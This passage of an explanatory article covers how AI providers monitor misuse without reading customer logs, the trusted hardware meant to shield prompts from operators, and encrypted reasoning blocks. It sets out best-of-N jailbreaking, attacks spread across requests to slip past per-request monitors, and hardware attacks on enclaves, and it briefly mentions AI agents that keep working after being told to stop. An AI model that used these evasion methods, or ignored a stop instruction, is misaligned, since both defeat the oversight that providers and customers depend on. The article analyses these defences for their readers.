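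Martin Shelton of the Freedom of the Press Foundation called it "a human trust problem". Alice has always had to trust Bob not to take screenshots and store them on somebody's server. But a screenshot takes effort and shows one screen, while a single request to ChatGPT can search years of messages from everyone Bob knows. The people who wrote to Hushmail's webmail users faced a similar risk.

The plugin can write messages as well as read them. It normally asks Bob to approve each message before sending, but he can let it send them automatically. Alice then receives a properly encrypted text from Bob's account and can't tell from the encryption whether Bob or ChatGPT wrote it.

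## Can a provider detect misuse in logs its staff cannot read?

A provider can detect misuse in logs its staff cannot read, but only if its software reads them. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both announced such systems for business customers. Banks, hospitals and law firms often can't let an outside company's employees see their data, while both providers want to monitor how people use their most capable models. The customer keeps the logs, or the key to them, but still has to trust the provider's software, which searches the logs for signs of an attack.

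### Zero data retention and its exceptions

Many of these customers already had *zero data retention*, a provider's contractual promise not to keep prompts or outputs after processing a request. The model still needs plaintext to answer, so the promise, like Hushmail's promise to discard passphrases, is about what the server does afterwards. The customer cannot check it directly.

OpenAI offers zero data retention to approved customers of its API, the interface through which a company's own software sends requests to a model. By default, OpenAI keeps logs of these requests for up to 30 days to look for abuse. For customers with zero data retention, it leaves the prompts and outputs out of the logs.

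OpenAI does keep some data. To avoid repeating work on long prompts, it may store encrypted intermediate results for up to 24 hours on the machine that ran the model. If a customer runs a request in the background, the server holds the answer for about ten minutes for the customer to collect. The promise doesn't cover some features, such as file storage, which keep data until the customer deletes it. OpenAI also keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material so that a person can check them, because US law requires the company to report such material.

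### Attacks spread over many requests

According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), its existing safety checks for these customers judge each request separately. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* describes an example of what this can miss, which Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave to reporters. A person asks about a weakness in a company's software, then in a later conversation asks about remote access and what security tools can detect. Many people have good reasons to ask any one of these questions, but together they may mean that the person is preparing a break-in.

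Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes a cruder method, best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden prompt, hoping that the model will answer one of them. If each version has a 0.5% chance of working, the chance that at least one of 500 works is 1 − 0.995<sup>500</sup>, or about 92%. The repetition is obvious to anyone who has all 500 prompts, but a program that discards each prompt after checking it can't compare them.

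Stolen accounts cause a similar problem. A thief using an employee's credentials may send requests that each look ordinary, so only a change from the employee's usual behaviour reveals the theft. OpenAI also wants to catch AI agents that continue a task after being told to stop, which a program can't recognise without a record of the instruction.

So the provider has to keep some information about past requests. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), made this point about OpenAI's plan. In principle a provider could keep only a score for each request, but this would often not be enough. If each of Houze's questions is nearly harmless alone, each gets a low score, and a burglar's scores look much the same as those of a computer security student. Anthropic and OpenAI both concluded that somebody has to keep the text for a while.

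### Anthropic's 30-day rule

To detect misuse, Anthropic at first chose to keep the text itself. On 9 June 2026 it began to require 30 days' retention for Claude Mythos 5, which only approved partners can use, and Claude Fable 5, a generally available version with more safeguards. By late November, Anthropic's *Covered Models* listed six models under the rule, up to Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2. The rule changed nothing for consumers, whose chats Anthropic already stored, but businesses that had zero data retention could now keep it only on other Claude models.

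Anthropic stores the logs of customers who buy access from it directly. If a customer uses Claude through Amazon's Bedrock or Google's cloud, that company keeps the logs. Eligible customers can add their own encryption keys. Anthropic's software searches the logs, and by default no employee can read them. If the software flags something, a small group of approved reviewers can read the conversation, and Anthropic records that access.

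Anthropic deletes the logs after 30 days unless the software has flagged them or the law requires the company to keep them. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that Anthropic can keep flagged content for up to two years and decides for itself what to flag.

Many businesses and the ARC Prize Foundation refused these terms. The foundation tests the reasoning of AI models and didn't want to expose its secret questions. In an August risk report, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, Anthropic had predicted that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, but called it "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests".

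### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

On 19 August, about a week after that report, OpenAI previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. According to The Next Web, The Wall Street Journal interpreted the announcement as an attempt to win customers who disliked Anthropic's rule.

In the main version, the customer stores the prompts and outputs on infrastructure it controls, and OpenAI's automated systems scan them for patterns that suggest misuse. When the systems find one, the customer gets a full alert. OpenAI gets only the category and severity of the suspected activity, and can use these to decide whether to act against the account. Its staff don't see the content unless the customer shares it, perhaps to appeal. The exception for images of child abuse still applies.

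The August announcement described a second version, in which OpenAI stores the content encrypted with keys that the customer controls and OpenAI's staff don't have. By November, OpenAI's developer documentation had an option called Private Retention, under which OpenAI keeps encrypted logs on its own infrastructure and excludes them from human review "unless required by applicable law". The entry doesn't mention customer keys. The legal exception may be meant only for images of child abuse, but as written it would cover any lawful demand.

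Judging by the documentation, OpenAI also differs less from Anthropic than it seemed to in August. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero data retention from a particular customer on a particular model, with prior written notice. It can move the customer to Private Retention or, if it thinks this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent a severe risk, to Safety Retention, under which people may read whatever its software flags.

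OpenAI planned to start the rollout in September, after testing it with early customers that reportedly included Microsoft and Databricks. Its documentation now lists zero data retention with Private Safety Processing as an option for customers who set up their own storage and meet other technical requirements.

### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

In September Anthropic announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it designed with more than 100 customers. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, a business can keep the logs in its own account at Amazon, Microsoft or Google, under its own keys and access rules. Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of these logs for signs of serious misuse, such as stolen credentials or attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. It sends alerts directly to the customer,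 whose staff investigate.

Customer storage, customer keys and fully automated review are three separate options. A business that chooses the first two but not the third would presumably still be subject to review by Anthropic's employees. Anthropic charges nothing for any of them, though the cloud company bills the customer for storing and moving the logs.

Anthropic hasn't said how long the window is, as Help Net Security points out in *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. The length matters because an attacker can wait between questions. If the window were 30 days and somebody asked about a software flaw on 1 October and about remote access on 5 November, it would never contain both questions.

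In late November, Anthropic was still describing a phased rollout, and under its request form, *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, applying did not guarantee access. Until the system is ready, Anthropic lets eligible customers use the Fable models with zero data retention for their own internal work, and it can withdraw this permission at any time. Its real-time checks still apply, but for now it has given up, for these customers, the retention it called essential in August. This may be because it considers large, well-known companies a low risk, or because it had lost too many of them as customers.

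The table compares the designs as of late November 2026.

| | 30-day rule | Private Safety Processing, customer's storage | Private Safety Processing, OpenAI's storage | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logs stored by | Anthropic or the cloud company | Customer | OpenAI | Customer, if it chooses |
| Customer controls the key | Optional | Yes | Yes, according to the August announcement | Optional |
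| Software that reads plaintext | Anthropic's | OpenAI's | OpenAI's | Anthropic's |
| Alert goes to | Anthropic | Customer; OpenAI gets category and severity | Customer; OpenAI gets category and severity | Customer |
| Provider's staff can read flagged text | Yes, approved reviewers | Only if the customer shares it | Only if the customer shares it or the law requires it | No, if the customer chooses automated review |
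| Status | In force | Offered to approved customers | Offered; OpenAI can also require it | Rolling out in phases |

### What a customer-managed key can do

A customer-managed key is an encryption key that protects data the provider processes but that a business customer controls and can revoke. It usually unlocks the separate keys of individual records, like the second key in Google's storage system, but it belongs to the customer's account with a key service. To read a record, the provider's software must send the key service a request to unlock that record's key. The service logs the request and can reject it.

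Suppose a bank has stored 20,000 conversations with Claude this way, and Anthropic's software scans them every night. The bank's access record shows 20,000 requests a night. If it shows 20,000 more one day at noon, the bank's security team can ask Anthropic why. If the team disables the key, the next scan fails because the software can get only ciphertext. Hushmail's webmail users, by contrast, couldn't see when the server used their private keys, or stop it during a session.

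But disabling the key on Wednesday doesn't undo Tuesday's scan. The access record also doesn't show what happened to the plaintext, because it contains the same 20,000 entries whether the software deleted everything after looking for attacks or saved a copy.

Revoking a key can also be drastic. OpenAI lets business customers put their own key on a ChatGPT workspace, the account their employees share, and warns them that without the key the existing data is permanently inaccessible. To stop using its own key, a customer has to create a new workspace and leave the old data behind. *Rotating* the key, or replacing the secret material inside it, is less disruptive but protects only new data, so software that could already read the old logs still can.

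A large cloud company often runs the key service. OpenAI's version supports the key services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If the bank also keeps its logs with the company that runs its key service, it has moved some of its trust from the AI provider to that company, which it may already rely on for everything else.

### Who controls the program?

The provider writes the program that reads the logs. According to The Stack, Sholto Douglas of Anthropic wrote that monitoring would run on "automated systems we provide to you". Munish Kumar Sharma, head of information security at Wells Fargo, told Anthropic much the same from the customer's side: "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection."

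Anthropic's announcement doesn't say whose computers run the program, but it mentions that customers may pay egress fees, which cloud companies charge for moving data out of their systems. This suggests that at least some logs go to Anthropic for analysis. If the program ran entirely inside the bank's own account, the bank could block the program's outside connections or let through only the alerts. If it runs on Anthropic's computers, the bank can't see what else the program does with the text.

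Anthropic published a white paper on its 30-day rule, and OpenAI's documentation refers to one on Private Safety Processing. But a white paper doesn't prove that a server is running the program it describes. The published source code of Hushmail's applet likewise didn't prove that users were receiving that applet. After the two announcements, DeepLearning.AI noted in its article that neither company had published an independent audit or its criteria for calling something unsafe.

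The criteria matter because even a short alert can reveal what customers discuss. If somebody added a category called "mentions Carol" to the program, the provider would still receive only a category and a severity, and none of its staff would read a prompt. But it would learn which customers had discussed Carol, and when. So whether the alerts reveal as little as promised depends on the list of categories, which the provider can change.

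An AI provider could also make a change for one customer only. Hushmail needed to alter its login program to treat Bob differently from other users, but an AI provider already has separate settings for each business account. OpenAI's Safety Retention is one such setting, and it exposes one customer's flagged content to human readers. OpenAI promises to warn the customer first, but no technical limit enforces that promise.

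Sai Deep Tetali leads the team that builds OpenAI's privacy systems. In the conference talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali argues that encryption and hardware that proves which software it is running can give stronger guarantees than policies alone. Tetali also lists software updates as an unsolved problem. A provider has to update its monitoring often because attackers keep changing their methods, and each update is a chance to secretly add something else.

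### What an order could reach

Under the 30-day rule, a court could order Anthropic to hand over the logs it has stored for Bob's bank, much as it could with saved consumer chats. A customer-managed key would complicate this but might not prevent it. As long as the key is active, Anthropic's software can decrypt the logs, so a court might order the company to decrypt them. The bank could disable the key if it learned of the order in time, but blocking access to evidence might get it into legal trouble.

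If the bank stores the logs, Anthropic has much less to hand over, and investigators would probably go to the bank instead. The bank benefits because it would know about the order and could challenge it, whereas an order to a provider can be kept secret from the bank.

It is less clear whether someone suing the provider could obtain the logs. In the New York Times case, OpenAI said that the order to preserve deleted chats didn't affect customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI had never kept their data. But in American civil cases, a company may have to produce documents under its control even if somebody else stores them. A lawyer could argue that a provider has some control over logs its software reads every night. The bank would answer that the logs are its own and that the provider may only scan them. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has addressed this question, according to *Comparing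 OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*.

Wherever the logs are stored, the provider's server still handles each new prompt and answer as plaintext. A court could order the provider to copy them at that point, as the court in Cologne ordered Tutanota to copy incoming mail. Preventing this would take hardware that isolates the data while the model runs. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI began testing such hardware with a few customers on 25 November.

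### The case for logs the provider can read

Anthropic's original rule had advantages that the newer designs partly give up, such as letting a person check an alert by reading the conversation.

Being unable to read flagged prompts matters a great deal when attacks are rare, because most alerts can then be false. Suppose a provider monitors a million accounts, ten of which belong to attackers. If its software flags nine of those ten and one in a thousand of the others, it produces about 1,000 false alerts, and fewer than 1% of all alerts are real. A company that tests its clients' security might trigger an alert every week. A reviewer who can read the prompts can often clear such a customer in minutes. A reviewer who sees only "cyberattack, high severity" has to either ask for an explanation or suspend a customer who is probably innocent.

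The newer systems leave it to the customer to read the logs. Anthropic says many customers asked for this, because their own staff have clearance to see privileged legal documents or reports on drug safety. Customers can also check things the provider can't. If a bank employee's account sends 4,000 requests at three in the morning, the bank can find out whether the employee was working or on holiday. But Help Net Security warns that customers now need staff to review the alerts, and a small company may not have a security team that can do it.

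Sending the alert to the customer works badly when the customer is the attacker. A criminal group that signed up through a front company would be warned that its activity looked suspicious. A dishonest administrator at a genuine company might see the alert first. Under Private Safety Processing, OpenAI at least gets the category and severity. To have people read the customer's flagged prompts, it would have to give written notice, which would also warn the attacker. Both providers limit their systems to approved customers, which makes a front company less likely but doesn't help much against a dishonest administrator.

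Customers who store the logs can also alter them. An administrator who has used the model to plan a theft could delete or edit those conversations before the next scan. If the provider held the logs, the administrator would need help from someone at the provider. Neither announcement describes a check for missing or altered records. The provider could run one while storing little data itself, for example by keeping a hash of each conversation and checking the customer's copy against it.

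An attacker might also spread the work over several companies, using one stolen account at Bob's bank and another at a hospital. A provider that could read both sets of logs could notice the same unusual prompts in each. If each company has its own logs and its own key, the software would have to combine information from both, and neither announcement explains whether it can. The bank's security team can't compare the logs itself because it never sees the hospital's.

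## Can hardware keep the operator out while the model runs?

Hardware can stop an operator's staff from reading a conversation while the model runs, as long as they don't tamper with the machine and someone outside the company inspects its software. The processor isolates part of the computer, called a *trusted execution environment* (TEE), from everything else on the machine. The model needs plaintext, so the server still decrypts Bob's question, but only in memory that the machine's administrators aren't supposed to be able to read.

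In an ordinary data centre, services run in virtual machines, simulated computers that share a physical one. The software that manages them, the hypervisor, can read all their memory. In a trusted execution environment (TEE), the processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory with keys that the hypervisor never receives. Large models run mainly on graphics processors (GPUs), so they need protection too. NVIDIA's recent GPUs have a confidential mode that encrypts data moving between the GPU and the main processor and closes the connections engineers use for debugging.

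### How Bob's phone checks a server

Isolation doesn't help Bob if the isolated program saves his questions, so his phone also has to find out which program is running. It does this by *remote attestation*, in which the hardware signs a statement identifying its software. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a white paper that the company last updated in October 2026, describes the process in detail. In simplified form, it works like this:

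1. When the server starts, the processor computes a hash of the software it loads. This hash is the *measurement*.
2. Bob's phone contacts the server and sends it a random number.
3. The software in the TEE generates a key pair and keeps the private key there.
4. The processor signs a report that ties together the measurement, the public key and Bob's random number. Each chip has its own signing key, and a certificate from the manufacturer vouches for it.
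5. Bob's phone checks the signature and the certificate. It also checks that the report contains his random number, so that nobody can pass off an old report as new, and that a public log lists the measurement.
6. If every check succeeds, the phone agrees on a session key with the TEE and sends the question encrypted with that key.

The operator's other machines carry the question to the TEE, but they only ever have ciphertext.

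If Hushmail had run its login program this way, a version that saved Bob's passphrase would have had a different measurement. His device would have refused to connect unless Hushmail listed that version in the log, where researchers could have found it. The log does for a server's program what the browser checks described earlier do for a web page. Bob's bank could use the same method to check which monitoring program reads its logs.

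But attestation only identifies the program. If an operator lists a version that copies every question containing the word "Carol", and nobody examines that version, Bob's phone will accept it. Examining the software is a lot of work. Meta releases a new version of its basic server software about once a week, which is one of a dozen components with their own entries in the log.

If the operator publishes its source code and uses reproducible builds, researchers can check that the code produces the listed measurement. Tinfoil, which sells private AI services, says in its documentation that this check is too slow to run at every connection, so its software instead compares the server's measurement with a published one. Bob then depends on someone else to have read and compiled the code.

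### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests too demanding for the models on an iPhone. *Private Cloud Compute*, the article that announced it, says that Apple built the servers around its own chips and left out tools that administrators normally rely on. Staff can't log in remotely to a running server, and the server has no general logging system, so only certain predefined records and statistics can leave it. The software deletes each request after returning the answer. Each server also encrypts its storage with random keys that it discards when it restarts, so nobody can later read data that a program wrote there by mistake.

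Hushmail could pick out Bob's account and treat it differently, which Apple tried to make impossible in its own system. Bob's request carries no name or account number, only a single-use credential showing that it is valid. Another company relays the request, which hides his IP address. Apple's load balancer, the system that spreads requests over the servers, then selects a small group of servers without receiving Bob's identity, and his phone encrypts the request so that only those servers can decrypt it.

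Suppose an attacker has secretly taken over one of 1,000 servers, and phones encrypt each request so that ten of the servers can decrypt it. The attacker can decrypt about 1% of all requests but can't choose whose. If one of those requests is Bob's, only its contents can link it to him.

This also affects what a court could get. Hushmail limited its cooperation to the accounts named in an order, but Apple could not collect only Bob's requests on these servers. It would have to weaken the service for everyone and record the altered software in the public log. Bob's phone would be an easier target, because Apple writes its operating system and could sign an update that copied his question before encrypting it. In the San Bernardino case, a court ordered Apple to make something similar, a signed file that would run on only one phone.

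Apple promises to log the measurement of every version it uses and to publish the software itself within 90 days. A malicious version could therefore handle requests for up to three months before outsiders could examine it. Apple publishes most of the software in compiled form, which is harder to read than source code, but it also releases the source of some critical parts. Researchers can run a simulated server on a Mac. AppleInsider reports that Apple pays up to $1 million for the most serious flaws.

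Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) praised the attempt to prevent targeting but warned that attestation would give users only limited guarantees, because Apple effectively owns the keys that sign it. Apple designs the chips, certifies the servers and writes the software on both the server and the phone, so it would not need another company's help to certify a false server. To make this harder, Apple takes high-resolution images of each server's components before sealing it, and an outside observer monitors the inspection before certification.

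In 2026 Apple began to run part of the service in Google's data centres, on Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, hardware from at least two independent suppliers must attest to the software on any component that could leak users' data. This requirement partly answers Trail of Bits' objection, but only for these servers, and Google's staff rather than Apple's have physical control of them. Apple keeps a permanent record of the Google hardware it uses, and iPhones trust only software that Apple has approved. Apple planned to add the full set of protections gradually over a summer preview, so the first users may not have had all of them.

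### WhatsApp's Private Processing

Meta can't read WhatsApp messages in transit, so it needed a new system, Private Processing, to offer summaries of them. The system uses AMD processors and NVIDIA GPUs to summarise unread messages and suggest wording when users ask. According to PPC Land, it also began running Incognito Chat, a private mode for talking to Meta's chatbot, in 2026.

Unlike Apple, Meta depends on other companies for its attestation. AMD vouches for the processors, and Cloudflare keeps the log. Meta notes that the log is a simple list without linked hashes, so outsiders are less able to detect a missing entry and have to trust Cloudflare more. Users can export a report of what their phone sent and which software processed it, but the feature is off by default.

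Meta lets eligible researchers inspect all the programs, but keeps the models and the *system prompts* (its standing instructions to the models) private. The log shows only that these have changed. A researcher could therefore find code that copied Bob's messages, but not an instruction to make the summaries more favourable to Meta. So the system does more to stop Meta from secretly reading conversations than from secretly influencing the answers.

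Some of what Bob writes can also leave the TEE in web searches. If a question needs recent information, the model may send up to five searches of up to 100 characters each, which pass through Meta's ordinary servers in plaintext on the way to a search company. A search about the lump on his neck could include details from his question. Meta doesn't attach Bob's identity to the searches, and he can view them or turn searching off.

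Before the launch, Meta hired Trail of Bits to look for flaws. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 problems, eight of them severe. The worst ones show how attestation can succeed on a server that is not safe:

- The server loaded some settings after the processor had taken the measurement. A rogue employee could have used them to make it run malicious code, and Bob's phone would still have received a valid report.
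- The measurement left out tables that describe the machine's hardware. A malicious hypervisor could have used false tables to give an imaginary device access to the protected memory.
- The reports didn't include a random number from the user's phone. Someone who broke into one TEE once could have reused its report and keys to run a false server indefinitely.

Meta fixed these. In all, it resolved 16 of the problems before launch, partly resolved four, and chose not to fix eight minor ones. Trail of Bits still considered it hard for outsiders to reproduce the server software exactly. The audit is a strong reason to let experts examine such a system before anyone uses it, because Bob's phone couldn't have detected any of these flaws.

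### Google, Confer and Anthropic

Google runs the Gemini models in Private AI Compute on its own AI chips, called TPUs. In *Private AI Compute*, Google promises that personal data stays inside a sealed environment that remote attestation connects to the user's device. In a technical brief, Google describes the TPU platform as "comparable to a typical TEE" and says that administrators can't get into the programs running there. Google first used the system on its Pixel phones, for Magic Cue, which makes suggestions, and for summaries in the voice recorder. TechInformed reports that an outside auditor validated the initial design, which is useful evidence but can't show which software is answering Bob's request today.

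Confer is a much smaller chatbot service from Moxie Marlinspike, who co-created Signal. It opened to the public around the start of 2026 and uses open-weight models, which anybody can download. Confer encrypts saved chats with a key that stays with the user, and sends a chat to a TEE only when the user continues it. This resembles the design sketched earlier for Bob's ChatGPT history. Confer publishes its server software's source code and builds it reproducibly, so outsiders can compute the measurement themselves. But if Bob uses Confer in a browser, Confer's website also supplies the program that checks the server.

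*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs, sets out design principles for such systems. It distinguishes three parties: the user, the company that owns the model, and the company that owns the computers. The distinction matters when Claude runs in another company's cloud, because a TEE can prevent the cloud company from reading Bob's question and still let Anthropic's own software save it. To rule this out, Bob has to be able to check the software as well as the hardware. The paper also discusses protecting the model's weights from the cloud company, a separate goal that needs its own design.

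### Attacks on the hardware

In 2025 researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat Intel's and AMD's TEEs with cheap equipment. The researchers used an *interposer*, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot.

The attacks exploit a weakness in how these processors encrypt memory, which is that writing the same data to the same address twice produces the same ciphertext. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), fixing this requires a change to the hardware. An older Intel design for personal computers varied the encryption with every write, but *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) explains that Intel gave this up on servers to support much more encrypted memory.

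*Battering RAM* was the cheapest attack. Its interposer cost about $50, according to The Hacker News. The device made two memory addresses point to the same physical location, which let the researchers access protected data. *WireTap* used the encrypted traffic to build a dictionary that matched ciphertexts to plaintexts. Both attacks worked only on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory.

TEE.fail extended the WireTap attack to the newer DDR5 memory. The researchers built their interposer for less than $1,000, partly from second-hand equipment, while earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000. They also needed control of the server's operating system. According to an account shared by Schneier (2025) in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, the attack takes three minutes.

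TEE.fail's main target was the key that signs attestation reports. When the processor uses this key, it reads values from a small table, and part of the key determines which value it reads. If each step uses four bits of a 256-bit key, the table has 16 values, and the attacker records the ciphertext of each one. The processor reads the table 64 times, and each time the attacker recognises the ciphertext and learns four more bits.

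Chuang and colleagues took an Intel key from a machine that Intel's checks rated as fully up to date. They could then use the key to forge reports for computers that had no protection. They also got a server to pass NVIDIA's attestation by using a report from another computer's GPU. If Bob's phone accepted such a forgery, it would send his question to a machine whose owner could read everything.

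The manufacturers did not promise a fix. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that its technology is not meant to stop physical attacks of this kind. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no countermeasures.

This position is reasonable if a TEE only has to protect a customer from hackers and other tenants of a guarded data centre. It is much less reassuring if the TEE has to protect Bob from the operator, because the operator employs the guards. Some services now accept only particular processors or check where a server is. Meta, for example, logs the identities of its approved machines. This stops a stranger from posing as Meta with a key extracted from a second-hand server, but it doesn't stop Meta from tampering with a server on its own list. Meta's anonymous routing would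 still make it hard for Meta to steer Bob's requests to that server.

Later attacks needed no physical access. In April 2026 Intel responded to TDXRay, an attack on its TEEs by researchers from the University of California San Diego, the German research centre CISPA, and Google. *OTRO* (2026) explains how TDXRay recovers prompts. To turn Bob's question into tokens, software looks up each piece of text in a table. A malicious hypervisor can't read the encrypted table, but it can detect which parts of memory the software uses. The attacker first enters known prompts to learn where each entry is, then follows the lookups as Bob's question comes in. The reconstructed prompts were more than 90% similar to the originals.

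According to Intel's *TDXRay* (2026), developers can prevent this by changing the software inside the TEE so that its memory use doesn't depend on secret data. Apple's system in Google's data centres uses Intel's technology, but Apple also attests and publishes the hypervisor and other software outside the TEE. To spy on the lookups, someone would first have to get altered software past those checks.

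AMD's processors had a similar problem. The primer *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) cites a May 2026 paper on a software-only attack that extracted the secret an EPYC Milan chip uses to derive its attestation keys. Updating the servers afterward doesn't make a copied key secret again.

### Who Bob still has to trust

To use any of these systems, Bob has to trust the chip maker, whoever writes the software, and whoever has physical access to the machines. The chip maker could certify a fake processor. The software's author could add a flaw that no researcher notices, either on the server or in the app that checks the server. Someone with access to the machines could install an interposer.

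These risks are more serious when one company fills all three roles, because it can act without anyone else's cooperation. The table compares the systems that large companies run.

| System | Chips from | Software from | Machines held by | Outsiders can inspect | Use in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private Cloud Compute, Apple's data centres | Apple | Apple | Apple | All server software, within 90 days; some source code | Apple's AI features |
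| Private Cloud Compute, Google's data centres | Intel, NVIDIA, Google | Apple | Google | All server software, according to Apple's plan | Added in 2026, with protections phased in |
| Private AI Compute | Mainly Google | Google | Google | Technical brief; an auditor validated the initial design | AI features on Pixel phones |
| Private Processing | AMD, NVIDIA | Meta | Meta | Programs, for eligible researchers; not models or prompts | WhatsApp summaries, writing help and Incognito Chat |

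Meta states that it does not try to stop a conspiracy with its chip suppliers. A court or government might order a supplier to help, and Bob and the operator might not learn of the order.

The GPU is another weak point. *CloakLM* (2026) explains that NVIDIA's confidential mode controls which programs can read the GPU's memory but doesn't encrypt the contents, because encryption would make the model much too slow. Meta accepts this risk for now because the memory sits in the same package as the processor and works so fast that its signals would be hard to intercept.

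### The cost in speed

Running a model in a TEE now slows it by anywhere from almost nothing to about a third, depending on the equipment and how well engineers have set it up. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same models with and without protection on a server with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs. Protection reduced output by 1% to 3% with careful configuration and by 30% to 40% with standard software, and it slowed training by 10% to 13%. Asad and Grunseid work for a confidential computing company, but they describe their settings in enough detail for others to repeat the tests.

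The GPU calculates as fast with protection as without it, but encrypting its communication with other parts of the machine adds a delay. In one test, sending the GPU a single command took 3.45 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it. A program that sent about 181 commands for each step of text generation took 2.4 times as long with protection. Bundling the commands together reduced the difference to 4%.

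*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) found larger slowdowns on a single GPU of the previous generation. With protection, the first token took 22% to 28% longer to arrive. Without it, the same machine produced 18% to 21% more text in the same time, so an operator that needed 100 unprotected GPUs would need roughly 120 protected ones. The extra GPUs are a real expense, but they probably wouldn't stop a large company from offering private conversations.

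Homomorphic encryption could in principle remove the need to trust the chip maker or anyone with physical access, because the server would never have the key. It is still far too slow for large models. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation*, ran a model with eight billion weights, while the largest have hundreds of billions or more. One pass over a 128-token prompt, enough to predict a single new token, took 366 seconds on an H100 GPU, compared with 1,652 seconds for an earlier method on the same hardware. If every token took 366 seconds, Bob would wait about 20 hours for a 200-token answer. *TurboFHE* (2026) spreads the work over several GPUs, but still calls it "computationally intensive and memory demanding". Fan and colleagues also assume that the server follows the agreed procedure. A dishonest operator could run a different model on Bob's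 encrypted question, and his phone would decrypt the answer without any sign that something was wrong.

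## Why do AI companies send customers reasoning they cannot decrypt?

AI companies send customers reasoning so that a model can continue an earlier line of thought even if the company hasn't stored it. They encrypt the reasoning so that the customer can't read it. The customer stores the ciphertext and the company keeps the key, which is the reverse of client-side encryption. Trusted execution environments also differ from this arrangement, because they use encryption to keep the operator out.

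A model's hidden reasoning, often called its *chain of thought*, can run from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands. ChatGPT shows users only a summary. Businesses that use a model through an API can also ask for a summary, and many receive an encrypted copy of the full text.

### One payment, two requests

Suppose Bob's bank uses an AI agent to check payment orders, and Alice's order to pay Carol 100 dollars arrives. The agent needs to look up Carol's account in the bank's own database, so the job takes two requests to OpenAI. According to OpenAI's guide for developers, the exchange works roughly like this if the bank has zero data retention:

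1. The bank's software sends Alice's order, with a list of tools the model may use.
2. The model reasons about the order and asks for Carol's account record.
3. OpenAI's server encrypts the reasoning and returns it in a field named `encrypted_content`, along with the request for the record.
4. The bank's software stores everything it received and looks up the record.
5. It sends a second request containing the order, the encrypted reasoning and Carol's record.
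6. The server decrypts the reasoning and gives it to the model with the rest. The model then approves or rejects the payment.

Without the encrypted block, the model would have to work out again why it wanted the record. A customer that lets OpenAI store its responses, which is the default, can send the ID of the previous response instead of the block. OpenAI's *Conversation state* says the company keeps these responses for 30 days. Customers with zero data retention can't do this because, according to OpenAI's *Your data*, the company ignores their requests to store responses.

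Anthropic's API does much the same with a *thinking block*. One field can hold a readable summary, and another, named `signature`, contains the full reasoning in encrypted form. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the server decrypts this field to reconstruct the original text. The name is confusing, because the field didn't seem to contain a digital signature when the cryptographer Matthew Green tested it for *Let’s talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026).

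The bank can keep a block, delete it or decline to send it back but, unlike the developer, can't read or alter it. If OpenAI's server gave the model a changed version of the reasoning in step 6, the bank couldn't tell. The bank also pays for the full reasoning at the same rate as for the answer.

### Redacted thinking

Anthropic used to encrypt reasoning only occasionally. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model, returned its full reasoning in readable form unless Anthropic's safety systems flagged a passage. In that case, the server encrypted some or all of the reasoning block and returned it as *redacted thinking*. When the customer sent the block back, the server decrypted it so the model could continue. AWS's *Thinking encryption*, a guide for businesses that use Claude through Amazon, suggested telling users that some reasoning had been "automatically encrypted for safety reasons".

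Encryption became standard with Claude 4. AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026) says that these models return a summary of their reasoning and an encrypted copy of the full text. On Anthropic's newest models, the API returns the summary only if the customer asks for it. AWS says Claude 4 models don't produce redacted blocks, but Anthropic still tells developers to be ready for them.

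### Which reasons require secrecy?

OpenAI introduced encrypted reasoning in May 2025 for customers with zero data retention. In *New tools and features in the Responses API* (2025), it said that reusing earlier reasoning makes its models more intelligent and cheaper to run, and that these customers could now reuse reasoning without OpenAI storing any of it. This explains why the bank gets a copy but not why the copy is encrypted, since the model could continue just as well from a readable one.

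Companies also encrypt reasoning to stop customers from editing it. If the bank could rewrite it, a dishonest employee might add the sentence "I have confirmed that Carol is owed 900 dollars", and the model might treat this as its own conclusion. Anthropic says its API uses the signature field to verify that Claude generated a block. Green found that changing any part of the ciphertext produced an error at both companies, as it would with authenticated encryption. But a company can prevent edits without hiding the reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's blocks had readable text and a signature field for checking it, much as Bob can read Alice's signed message and check that nobody has changed it.

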